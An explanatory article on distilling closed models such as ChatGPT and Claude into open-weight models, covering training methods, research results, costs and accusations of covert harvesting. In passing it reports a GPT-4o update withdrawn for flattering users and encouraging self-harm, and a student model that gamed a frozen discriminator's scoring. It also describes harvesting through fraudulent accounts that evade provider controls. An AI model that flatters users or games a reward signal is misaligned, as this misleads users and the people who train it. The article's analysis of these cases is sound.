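# Open-weight models trained on closed-model outputs

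## What does it mean to train an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs?

To train an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs, a developer collects text produced by a proprietary system such as ChatGPT or Claude, uses it as training examples, and publishes the resulting model for anyone to download. Builders of small open chat models took up the practice in 2023, and by 2026 American companies and security agencies were accusing several Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. The practice matters for policy because nobody can reliably monitor or cut off people who have downloaded the open model, whereas the closed model's owner can do both to its customers.

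### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. A leading model's finished weights probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Anyone who has that file can run the model and alter it.

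The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing its weights. Customers use the model through the developer's own service or an authorised provider's, often over an API (application programming interface), which receives requests and returns answers. Anyone can download the file for an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that this is usually wrong, because most developers publish neither the training data nor the training pipeline. Lambert (2026) makes the same distinction in *Open Language Models*, classing Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as open weights, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as open source because it comes with data and code.

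### Learning from example answers

A developer who wants a model to answer questions well usually starts from one that has already trained on a great deal of general text. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs prompts with example answers and adjusts the weights until the model becomes more likely to reproduce those answers, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The quantity to make small, the loss, is:

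L(θ) = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, yⱼ is the j-th token of the example answer, θ stands for the model's weights, and p is the probability the model gives to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula adds up the negative logarithm of this probability for every token in the answer. A token adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

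The formula is the same no matter who wrote y. A developer can pay people to write the answers, or send the prompts to a stronger model and save its answers. Training on another model's saved text is called output distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. The student is trained without access to the teacher's weights or probabilities.

### What probabilities carry that text leaves out

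The word "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and they meant something more specific by it. They wanted to compress a large network of their own into one cheap enough to deploy, so they trained the small network on the probabilities the large one gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that is still many times what it gives to "carrot", and the ratio shows how the teacher generalises. Since such small numbers barely affect training, they softened them with a temperature T:

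qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for answer i and qᵢ the resulting probability. At T = 1 this is the ordinary calculation. A higher T flattens the distribution, and the unlikely answers count for more.

On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 after plain training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. The plain training lacked the usual protections against overfitting, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one bias setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when the picture showed some other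 digit.

A short example shows what someone who sees only text misses. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer is "Canberra", and we assume that only three words exist to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Tuesday | Loss on the text alone | Loss on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
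| Student B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Output distillation gives both students the same loss because each assigned a probability of 0.60 to "Canberra", the only word in the example. Classical distillation weights the logarithm of each of the student's probabilities by the teacher's probability for that word, which gives Student B a higher loss. Training on the answer "Canberra" alone doesn't teach a student that Sydney is a better wrong answer than Tuesday.

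Enough text still carries some of this information. If the teacher picks its words at random in proportion to its probabilities, and someone asks the question a hundred times, about nine of the answers will be Sydney. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) gives the general result that the ordinary text loss, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher, equals the loss for matching the teacher's probabilities over whole answers. This is one reason the volume of collected text matters.

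In their machine translation experiments, Kim and Rush trained a teacher, ran it over the training sentences, kept the one translation its search procedure ranked highest for each, and trained a student on the results with the ordinary loss. For German to English, that single translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Students trained this way still did better on English to German than students that matched the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about as well on Thai to English. Kim and Rush could have used their teacher's probabilities throughout, but this method needs only its text, which makes it the direct precursor of training on a chatbot's answers.

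More terms have come into use since. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, uses "soft" distillation for matching the teacher's probabilities and "hard" distillation for training on its text. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) adds that soft distillation needs a "white-box" teacher, whose internals the trainer can access, while hard distillation works with a black-box teacher. Its example of hard distillation is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a set of compact Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its own larger model, R1.

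Developers who train on someone else's closed model have only its text to work with. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the technical form of distillation is impossible through an API because the services do not expose the necessary information. Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data" for what developers now do. The technical form is thriving inside companies. Hugging Face describes how DeepSeek built its V4 model by training a separate expert for each domain, then merging them into one student that wrote its own attempts while the experts graded every token. A customer with only API access cannot get such grades.

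### From harvested answers to published weights

A developer collects a closed model's outputs, trains another model (the student) on them, and publishes the student's weights.

Harvesting means collecting a closed model's outputs in bulk as training data. Besides finished answers, a developer may also want the teacher's grades for other models' work, or its reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. During this step the closed developer has its full set of controls, because every request passes through its service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists these controls as checking who customers are, monitoring what they do, enforcing rules of use, and patching or withdrawing the model. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to an earlier version, when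 outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Developers call such controls safeguards, along with filters and the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A company can also show customers less of what the model writes. According to Interconnects, Google probably stopped displaying Gemini's reasoning traces because it feared distillation. Many measures against harvesting would probably flag legitimate customers too, as Toner warned the senators.

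The student's developer runs the training on its own computers and doesn't need access to the teacher while doing so. *KD4MT* notes that hard distillation is also called "offline" because all the teacher's text can be produced beforehand. The closed developer therefore can't monitor what happens to the answers once they leave its service. It can still ban the account to stop the supply, but banning the account, updating the teacher or even withdrawing it completely doesn't affect text that someone has already saved. The company then has only a contractual claim, provided it can work out whom to bring it against. No weights have changed hands, so the student's developer still has to build a model. Toner is firm that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of a larger training process.

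If the student's developer keeps the new weights to itself, the ability spreads to only one more company. The public gets at most another service, whose operator can monitor users, ban them or shut the model down, though it may not do so. Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards even in a competitor's hands, and that the risk "multiplies" if their developers release them openly.

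Once the student's weights are published, no single operator controls the model. Its developer and the sites that host its files can stop further downloads, but they can't revoke existing copies, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and users can pass those copies on to one another. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can ensure that every copy receives a safety update either. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's retreat on GPT-4o with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

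The company whose model served as the teacher is in an even weaker position, since it has no relationship with the people who download the student. It can monitor use, ban users, and update or withdraw its model only on its own service, which may limit future collection of outputs but doesn't affect outputs already collected. People who use the student still face some constraints. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Commercial hosts know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Licences may also impose conditions, though Lambert notes that courts have tested few of them.

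How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of an open release, which is the risk it adds beyond what would exist without the release. Measuring that risk requires a baseline of tools people are assumed to have already, such as closed models, earlier open-weight models and web search. Marginal risk also depends on timing, specifically the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Casper and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025, put this lag at 6 to 12 months.

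### One word for three practices

"Distillation" now covers conduct that ranges from routine engineering to alleged fraud.

Authorised distillation happens inside a company or under a licence that permits it. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Toner describes the practice as routine among major developers.

Another kind of use breaches a provider's terms of service. A customer signs up under its own name and pays for its tokens, but trains a competing model on the answers, which the big API providers forbid in their terms. Enforcement has been light. Toner told the committee that companies largely accept academic distillation as long as the researchers do not set out to build a commercial rival. American academics and builders of open models used to worry a good deal about these terms, but the worry faded during 2024. Interconnects reports no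 known action against any of the smaller builders.

Covert harvesting also involves deceiving the closed model's provider about who is using it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

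The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for the leading developers, divides training on a closed model's outputs into authorised and "adversarial" forms. The adversarial form "often" involves covert access and "often" a breach of terms, so the label can cover both a start-up that pays under its own name but ignores one clause and an operator of thousands of false accounts. Critics also dispute the phrase "distillation attack". These distinctions matter for contracts, for criminal law and for what a provider can detect, but they don't affect the training itself. The student minimises the same loss on the same kind of text whether its developer had permission, broke a clause or lied about its identity. According to the Forum, the student's resulting abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtained and how much computing power was available to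 train on them.

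## How much ability can be copied through text alone?

A student model learns a teacher model's writing style from very little text. The teacher's knowledge and reasoning are harder to copy, and how much the student learns depends on what the text contains and how capable the student already was. Researchers worked this out in stages, starting with two chatbots from March 2023 that seemed to come close to ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars.

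### Two cheap chatbots

Meta's language model LLaMA could continue a text fluently but often failed to do what a user asked. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford team turned the version with 7 billion weights into an assistant. The team gave 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as samples and had it write and answer new instructions. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100.

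Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the group, but the judges had built Alpaca, and the test covered everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca also got plain facts wrong, such as giving Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. The group noted that Alpaca seemed prone to inventing things, even compared with its teacher.

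The Stanford group published Alpaca's training recipe and examples and put up a public demo, which it soon withdrew. It later released the weights for non-commercial use only, as a file of differences to add to LLaMA's weights. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its model's answers to develop competing models.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) came out 17 days after Alpaca. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats. Users had already made the text public, so LMSYS didn't have to buy answers from OpenAI, and OpenAI couldn't prevent its use by restricting accounts. Training took one day on eight A100s and cost about $300.

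To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 grade its answers to 80 questions against those of other chatbots. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% as many, and LMSYS announced "90% ChatGPT quality". But GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning. It released the weights and the code but not the training conversations.

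### What the raters missed

Within two months, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley had tested whether such models had really caught up. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they trained a series of ChatGPT imitators, separately varying the amount of ChatGPT text, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the size of the model trained on it. The models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion.

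The main dataset in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. Like LMSYS, the researchers got all of it for free. They then had about 70 crowd workers compare the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

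The group was impressed too, until it ran three tests with right and wrong answers: Natural Questions (facts about subjects that have Wikipedia articles), MMLU (exam questions in many academic fields) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). On all three, the imitators did no better than the LLaMA or GPT-2 models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. Scores improved steadily with larger base models, but not with more ChatGPT text.

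The crowd workers had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untrained LLaMA also produced a list 13% of the time, and the imitator trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was a list only 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for untrained LLaMA to 98% for the imitator. Gudibande and colleagues show two answers to a technical question about machine learning, each with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitator's is wrong throughout. A crowd worker without the relevant training, paid by the task, had little chance of noticing. GPT-4 gave similar ratings as the judge, which is a good reason to distrust Vicuna's 92%.

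The group got a very different result when it trained LLaMA only on a second dataset of 6,000 short questions and answers, which it had ChatGPT write in the style of Natural Questions.

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT text | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind as the test | 22 | 27 |

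ChatGPT scored 31, which was 11 points above the larger LLaMA. Training on the narrow dataset reduced that gap by 7 points, while training on the much bigger broad dataset widened it. Even in 2023, it was feasible to copy ability at one kind of task with a few thousand examples.

Both changes may reflect answer format as well as knowledge, though. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to write chatty paragraphs can lose points for facts it still has. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch caused the drop. The gain from the narrow dataset may also come partly from format, since its examples taught the short answers that the scoring requires.

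*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* attributes the overall failure to the fact that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, while fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. The imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of what a model sees in pretraining. It could even do harm. One of the paper's sample questions asks who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-O*, and the answer is Masi Oka. A model that already has this fact in its weights learns to state it when asked, but a model that lacks it can only lower its loss by raising the probability of a name it has no grounds for. Over thousands of such examples, it may learn to guess, giving plausible names with confidence.

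The paper concluded that imitation is a "false promise" and that builders of open models should work on better base models. But if weak base models are what limits copying, copying should work better as open base models improve, and the conclusion would eventually stop applying. The paper acknowledged this, saying that when two developers have equally competent base models, one can easily mimic the behaviour of the other's product. The researchers had also tested only plain fine-tuning, on whatever chat text they could find, and acknowledged that cleverer data collection might do better.

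### Explanations instead of answers

In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft used a LLaMA with 13 billion weights, the same size as Vicuna, but changed the training text. They prompted the teacher models to reason step by step and justify their answers, then trained on the explanations, about 5 million from ChatGPT followed by 1 million from GPT-4. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about level with ChatGPT, though well short of GPT-4.

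Orca's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that imitators learn only style, because the tasks have right answers. But they don't show how much the explanations in its training data helped, because Orca also had over 80 times as many examples as Vicuna. Gudibande and colleagues had acknowledged that an enormous and more varied dataset might succeed where theirs failed.

A problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, illustrates why an explanation should teach more than an answer. Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 counters from a pile of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For how many values of n up to 2024 can Bob force a win? The answer is 809.

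A student model trained on only the answer, 809, has three digits to learn from, and they are useless for any other problem. A worked solution starts with small piles and marks each as won or lost for the player about to move. The losing piles are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on, the numbers of the form 5m or 5m + 2. Between 1 and 2024 there are 404 of the first kind and 405 of the second, for a total of 809. Every token of this text adds its own term to the loss, so training pushes the student towards trying small cases, looking for a pattern and counting what fits it, all of which are useful on other problems.

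In 2023, the explanations used as training data came from models that answered more or less directly. Reasoning models, which appeared from late 2024, write thousands of tokens before they answer, trying approaches, noticing mistakes and going back. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) calls these traces "rich supervision signals". Training on them can give a smaller model strong reasoning without reinforcement learning, the expensive method developers usually use to create reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts of its own, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

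A more detailed trace isn't always better for a particular student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes what a trace contains from whether the student can use it. A trace that only restates the conclusion leaves out the reasoning, while a full derivation may include it in a form the student struggles to learn. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which equally correct traces, or traces from different teachers, produced students of different quality. Sometimes the training makes the student worse, which is why Interconnects calls the use of another model's outputs "fundamentally a research problem". Even a developer who has a million answers from the best closed model still has to find out which ones help.

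### A thousand traces from Gemini

In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed model that still displayed its traces at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs.

The group also used a technique it calls budget forcing when running the model. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the marker that ends the trace and inserts the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake. Budget forcing does not draw on Gemini's text, so the table gives scores with and without budget forcing. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at doctoral level.

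| Percentage correct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training on 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (the teacher) | 60.0 | – | – |

On the 2024 AIME, training on the traces alone closed 70% of the gap between Qwen and its teacher, Gemini. That figure is imprecise because the contest had only 30 problems. Qwen solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards, while Gemini solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues could not get scores for Gemini on the other two tests because its API kept returning errors, so the evidence that the student nearly matched the teacher comes from one mathematics contest. The evidence that training improved Qwen is stronger, since its scores rose on all three tests.

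The figure of 1,000 also understates how much the group took from closed models. It first collected Gemini's traces for 59,029 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded two Qwen models' attempts at the questions, and the group discarded any that either model could solve. Claude also sorted the questions by subject. The group finally drew 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with longer Gemini traces. Anyone starting from scratch would have needed the larger collection to find these examples, but once the group had published them, nobody else had to repeat the search.

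### Copied, or already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen's pretraining on trillions of tokens had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates" an ability already present. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the claim without hedging, describing the result as revealing that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights.

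Two of the group's findings fit this. First, training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 took 394 GPU-hours rather than 7 and brought no clear improvement. In a matched comparison, the model trained on the full set scored 53.3% on the AIME, and the one trained on 1,000 examples scored 50.0%. If the student were learning new mathematics from the traces, it should have learned much more from 59 times as many. Second, only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. The group kept the wrong ones because it wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and a student can evidently learn to check its work and try again from attempts that reach a wrong answer.

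Other results make it harder to accept that any sample of reasoning is enough to bring out an ability the model already has, because the choice of traces mattered so much. When the group picked 1,000 traces for variety of subject alone, the trained model got 26.7% on the AIME, the same as Qwen's score before this training. Training on 1,000 random traces gave 36.7%. The group also let the original Qwen answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but Qwen still scored lower than the trained model. This doesn't prove the ability was absent, since a model may sometimes reach the right answer but give a wrong one more often. It does show that users couldn't get the same performance from Qwen just by asking repeatedly.

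The findings of *The False Promise* and *s1* conflict less than they appear to. The 2023 imitation models copied the form of a chat answer, which doesn't make the content more accurate. Copying the form of a reasoning trace, with its trial cases, doubts and corrections, does help a model get more answers right, provided it knows enough mathematics for the checking to work. Neither experiment shows a model gaining broad factual knowledge from a modest amount of text. The experiments also differ in base model, kind of text and kind of test, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

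How easily a closed teacher could be replaced depends on what it contributes. If Gemini's traces mainly taught Qwen to use what it had already learned, many other teachers might work, and the group's follow-up supports this. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1.1 models replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are open. The group describes s1.1 as the better model.

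### Learning to pass for GPT-5

Most developers who copy from a closed model still fine-tune on the teacher's text, as Stanford did in 2023. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach when only an API is available, naming GPT-5 and Claude as examples. A known weakness of the method is that the student learns to predict the next token of text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Once it writes something the teacher never would have, it has to continue from text unlike anything it was trained on. If the chance of straying this way is 1% at each token, the student will get through a 300-token answer without straying only about 5% of the time.

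Training the student on its own attempts would fix this, but somebody has to grade them, and the closed model's probabilities, the natural source of grades, are out of reach. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a way at Microsoft Research to produce grades from text alone. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It gives each answer a score D, and for a teacher's answer y and a student's answer ŷ to the same prompt, its loss is:

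− log σ(D(y) − D(ŷ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is 0.69 if the discriminator scores the two answers equally, and 0.13 if it scores the teacher's answer 2 points higher. The student's reward is the discriminator's score for its answer, D(ŷ), and it learns by reinforcement to write answers that score higher. Both keep training, so the discriminator has to find subtler differences as the student gets better at imitating the teacher.

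The researchers had to keep updating the discriminator. When they froze it, the student learned to exploit its scoring after about 300 steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The student also needed a first round of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Without it, the discriminator could distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's too easily for its scores to be much use.

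One experiment trained open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training the largest model took about 30 hours on 16 H100s. GPT-4o then wrote its own answer to each test prompt and scored the model's answer against it. On prompts of the kind used in training, GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. The smallest Qwen improved from 45.8 to 47.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 48.9 with a new method, which closed about half the gap to GPT-5-Chat. The largest Qwen reached 52.1, which the researchers call comparable to GPT-5-Chat.

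That last claim deserves considerable skepticism. The largest Qwen had scored 50.0 before training on GPT-5-Chat's answers, so there were only 1.7 points to gain. On one of the three other sets of prompts, it scored 50.0 before that training and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. If a 14-billion-weight model from 2024 can match GPT-5-Chat on a test before copying anything from it, the test cannot show that copying produced parity. The grading instructions also asked GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, and the new method made this student wordier, averaging 439 tokens per answer against the teacher's 329. Human raters did prefer its answers to those of the ordinary fine-tuned student, usually by a wide margin, but the researchers didn't have them compare its answers with GPT-5-Chat's.

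Students trained by ordinary fine-tuning shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than students trained with the discriminator did, yet scored lower. On unfamiliar prompts, the fine-tuned students barely improved, and the largest Qwen got slightly worse on two of the three sets. The 2023 problem of copying the teacher's surface features therefore persisted with a far better teacher and far better students. The discriminator seems to reduce this problem, but it still rewards resemblance to the teacher, and Ye and colleagues themselves credit the method with capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". They report no test of factual knowledge, mathematics or code.

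In February 2026, *Distillation without the dark* reported a smaller replication by Baseten, which sells computing services for training models. Baseten trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2, which took about 10 hours on eight GPUs. The student beat a version given only the first round of fine-tuning, but GPT-5.2 beat both. Because GPT-4o was again the judge, the result confirms that the training works as described but doesn't show how much ability it transfers.

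### What a million answers cost

A developer can buy a great many answers for the price of a small base model. Suppose it wants a million of them at an average of 329 tokens, the length of GPT-5-Chat's answers in the Microsoft experiment, and that its prompts average 100 tokens. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of its three flagship models:

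output: 1,000,000 × 329 tokens = 329 million tokens × $50 per million = $16,450

input: 1,000,000 × 100 tokens = 100 million tokens × $10 per million = $1,000

The total is $17,450, or less than 2 cents per answer. Long reasoning or agentic work costs more. Interconnects guesses that the harvesting Anthropic reported used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last two columns use those figures and count every token as output.

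| Teacher | Output price per million tokens | A million answers of 329 tokens | A million of 10,000 tokens | A million of 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $17,450 | about $500,000 | about $1.25 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $3,490 | about $100,000 | about $250,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $175 | about $5,000 | about $12,500 |

These are list prices for ordinary service, and OpenAI offers the same models at half these rates on some terms. Costs are still falling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens, at lower cost. For comparison, Alpaca's developers paid just under a cent per example in 2023, using a far weaker teacher.

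Pretraining even a small model costs much more than the short answers. LMSYS gives 135,000 GPU-hours for pretraining the LLaMA model behind Vicuna. Vicuna's fine-tuning took 192 GPU-hours, about 0.14% of that. Training cost about $1.60 per GPU-hour for Vicuna and up to $4.20 for Alpaca, so pretraining that LLaMA would have cost roughly $210,000 to $560,000 at cloud prices of the time. A million short answers from GPT-6 Astra cost between 3% and 8% of that amount. LLaMA was small by today's standards, and the share would be far lower for a large current model.

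A million long traces from GPT-6 Astra, at 10,000 tokens each, would cost about as much as the upper estimate for pretraining LLaMA, and they may not be available at any price. OpenAI doesn't show its models' raw reasoning by default, and Google has hidden Gemini's since the *s1* experiment. Customers now get the finished answer but much less of the reasoning text that made the thousand examples in *s1* so effective.

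A million short answers is also a small dataset by current standards. The fine-tuning set for Ai2's Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, about 60 times as many as a million short answers would contain. Buying that much text would cost $1 million from GPT-6 Astra or $200,000 from GPT-6 Sol. According to Interconnects, whose author worked on Olmo 3, the team spent millions of GPU-hours producing synthetic data and didn't have that much computing capacity of its own. For a team in that position, a closed model's API is a way to rent computing power by the token without the large expense of building a cluster.

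These sums exclude the base model, which the student's developer must train or download. They also exclude reinforcement learning, on which the best current models depend. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and Interconnects points out that these have to come from the model being trained. A developer can buy a teacher's answers to start from, and perhaps its grades for the attempts, but still has to generate the attempts with its own model.

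## Who has harvested closed models' outputs, and how good is the evidence?

The builders of Alpaca and Vicuna disclosed whose text they had trained on. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse other companies of harvesting outputs on a much larger scale. Those companies have mostly kept quiet or denied it, so outsiders depend on what the accusers choose to publish.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

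In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Within days OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers said in documents accompanying the paper that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. The magazine also gives a stronger version of the denial, that R1 did not learn by copying examples from other language models.

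The weaker version could be true even if some of R1's training text came from ChatGPT, provided the model would have done about as well without that text. Both versions are also compatible with R1 having trained on ChatGPT text that DeepSeek never requested from OpenAI. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since 2022, so training data collected from the public web since then probably includes some. Peer review couldn't settle the matter because DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its full training data.

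OpenAI renewed the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. Computer Weekly quotes the memo as describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained about other Chinese developers and university laboratories. The memo was more specific than the 2025 accusation because it linked accounts to DeepSeek's staff. But it concerned what DeepSeek was still doing a year after R1 came out, so even if it is accurate, DeepSeek could be right about R1.

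The two companies were partly arguing about different things. One claim is that people working for DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs, another is that DeepSeek trained a particular model on them, and a third is that this training made the model better. OpenAI is well placed to prove the collection, which would have happened on its own service, but it can't see the training on DeepSeek's computers. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the harvested text, and only DeepSeek has everything needed to do that.

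### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has given far more figures than any other company. Its first disclosure was the February 2026 announcement about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 10 June it wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the letter's figures. Anthropic's third disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came in September. It accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five, including two that Anthropic had not accused before, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi.

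The last column of the table divides each total by the number of days, taking "May to July" as 92.

| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 640,000 |
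| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

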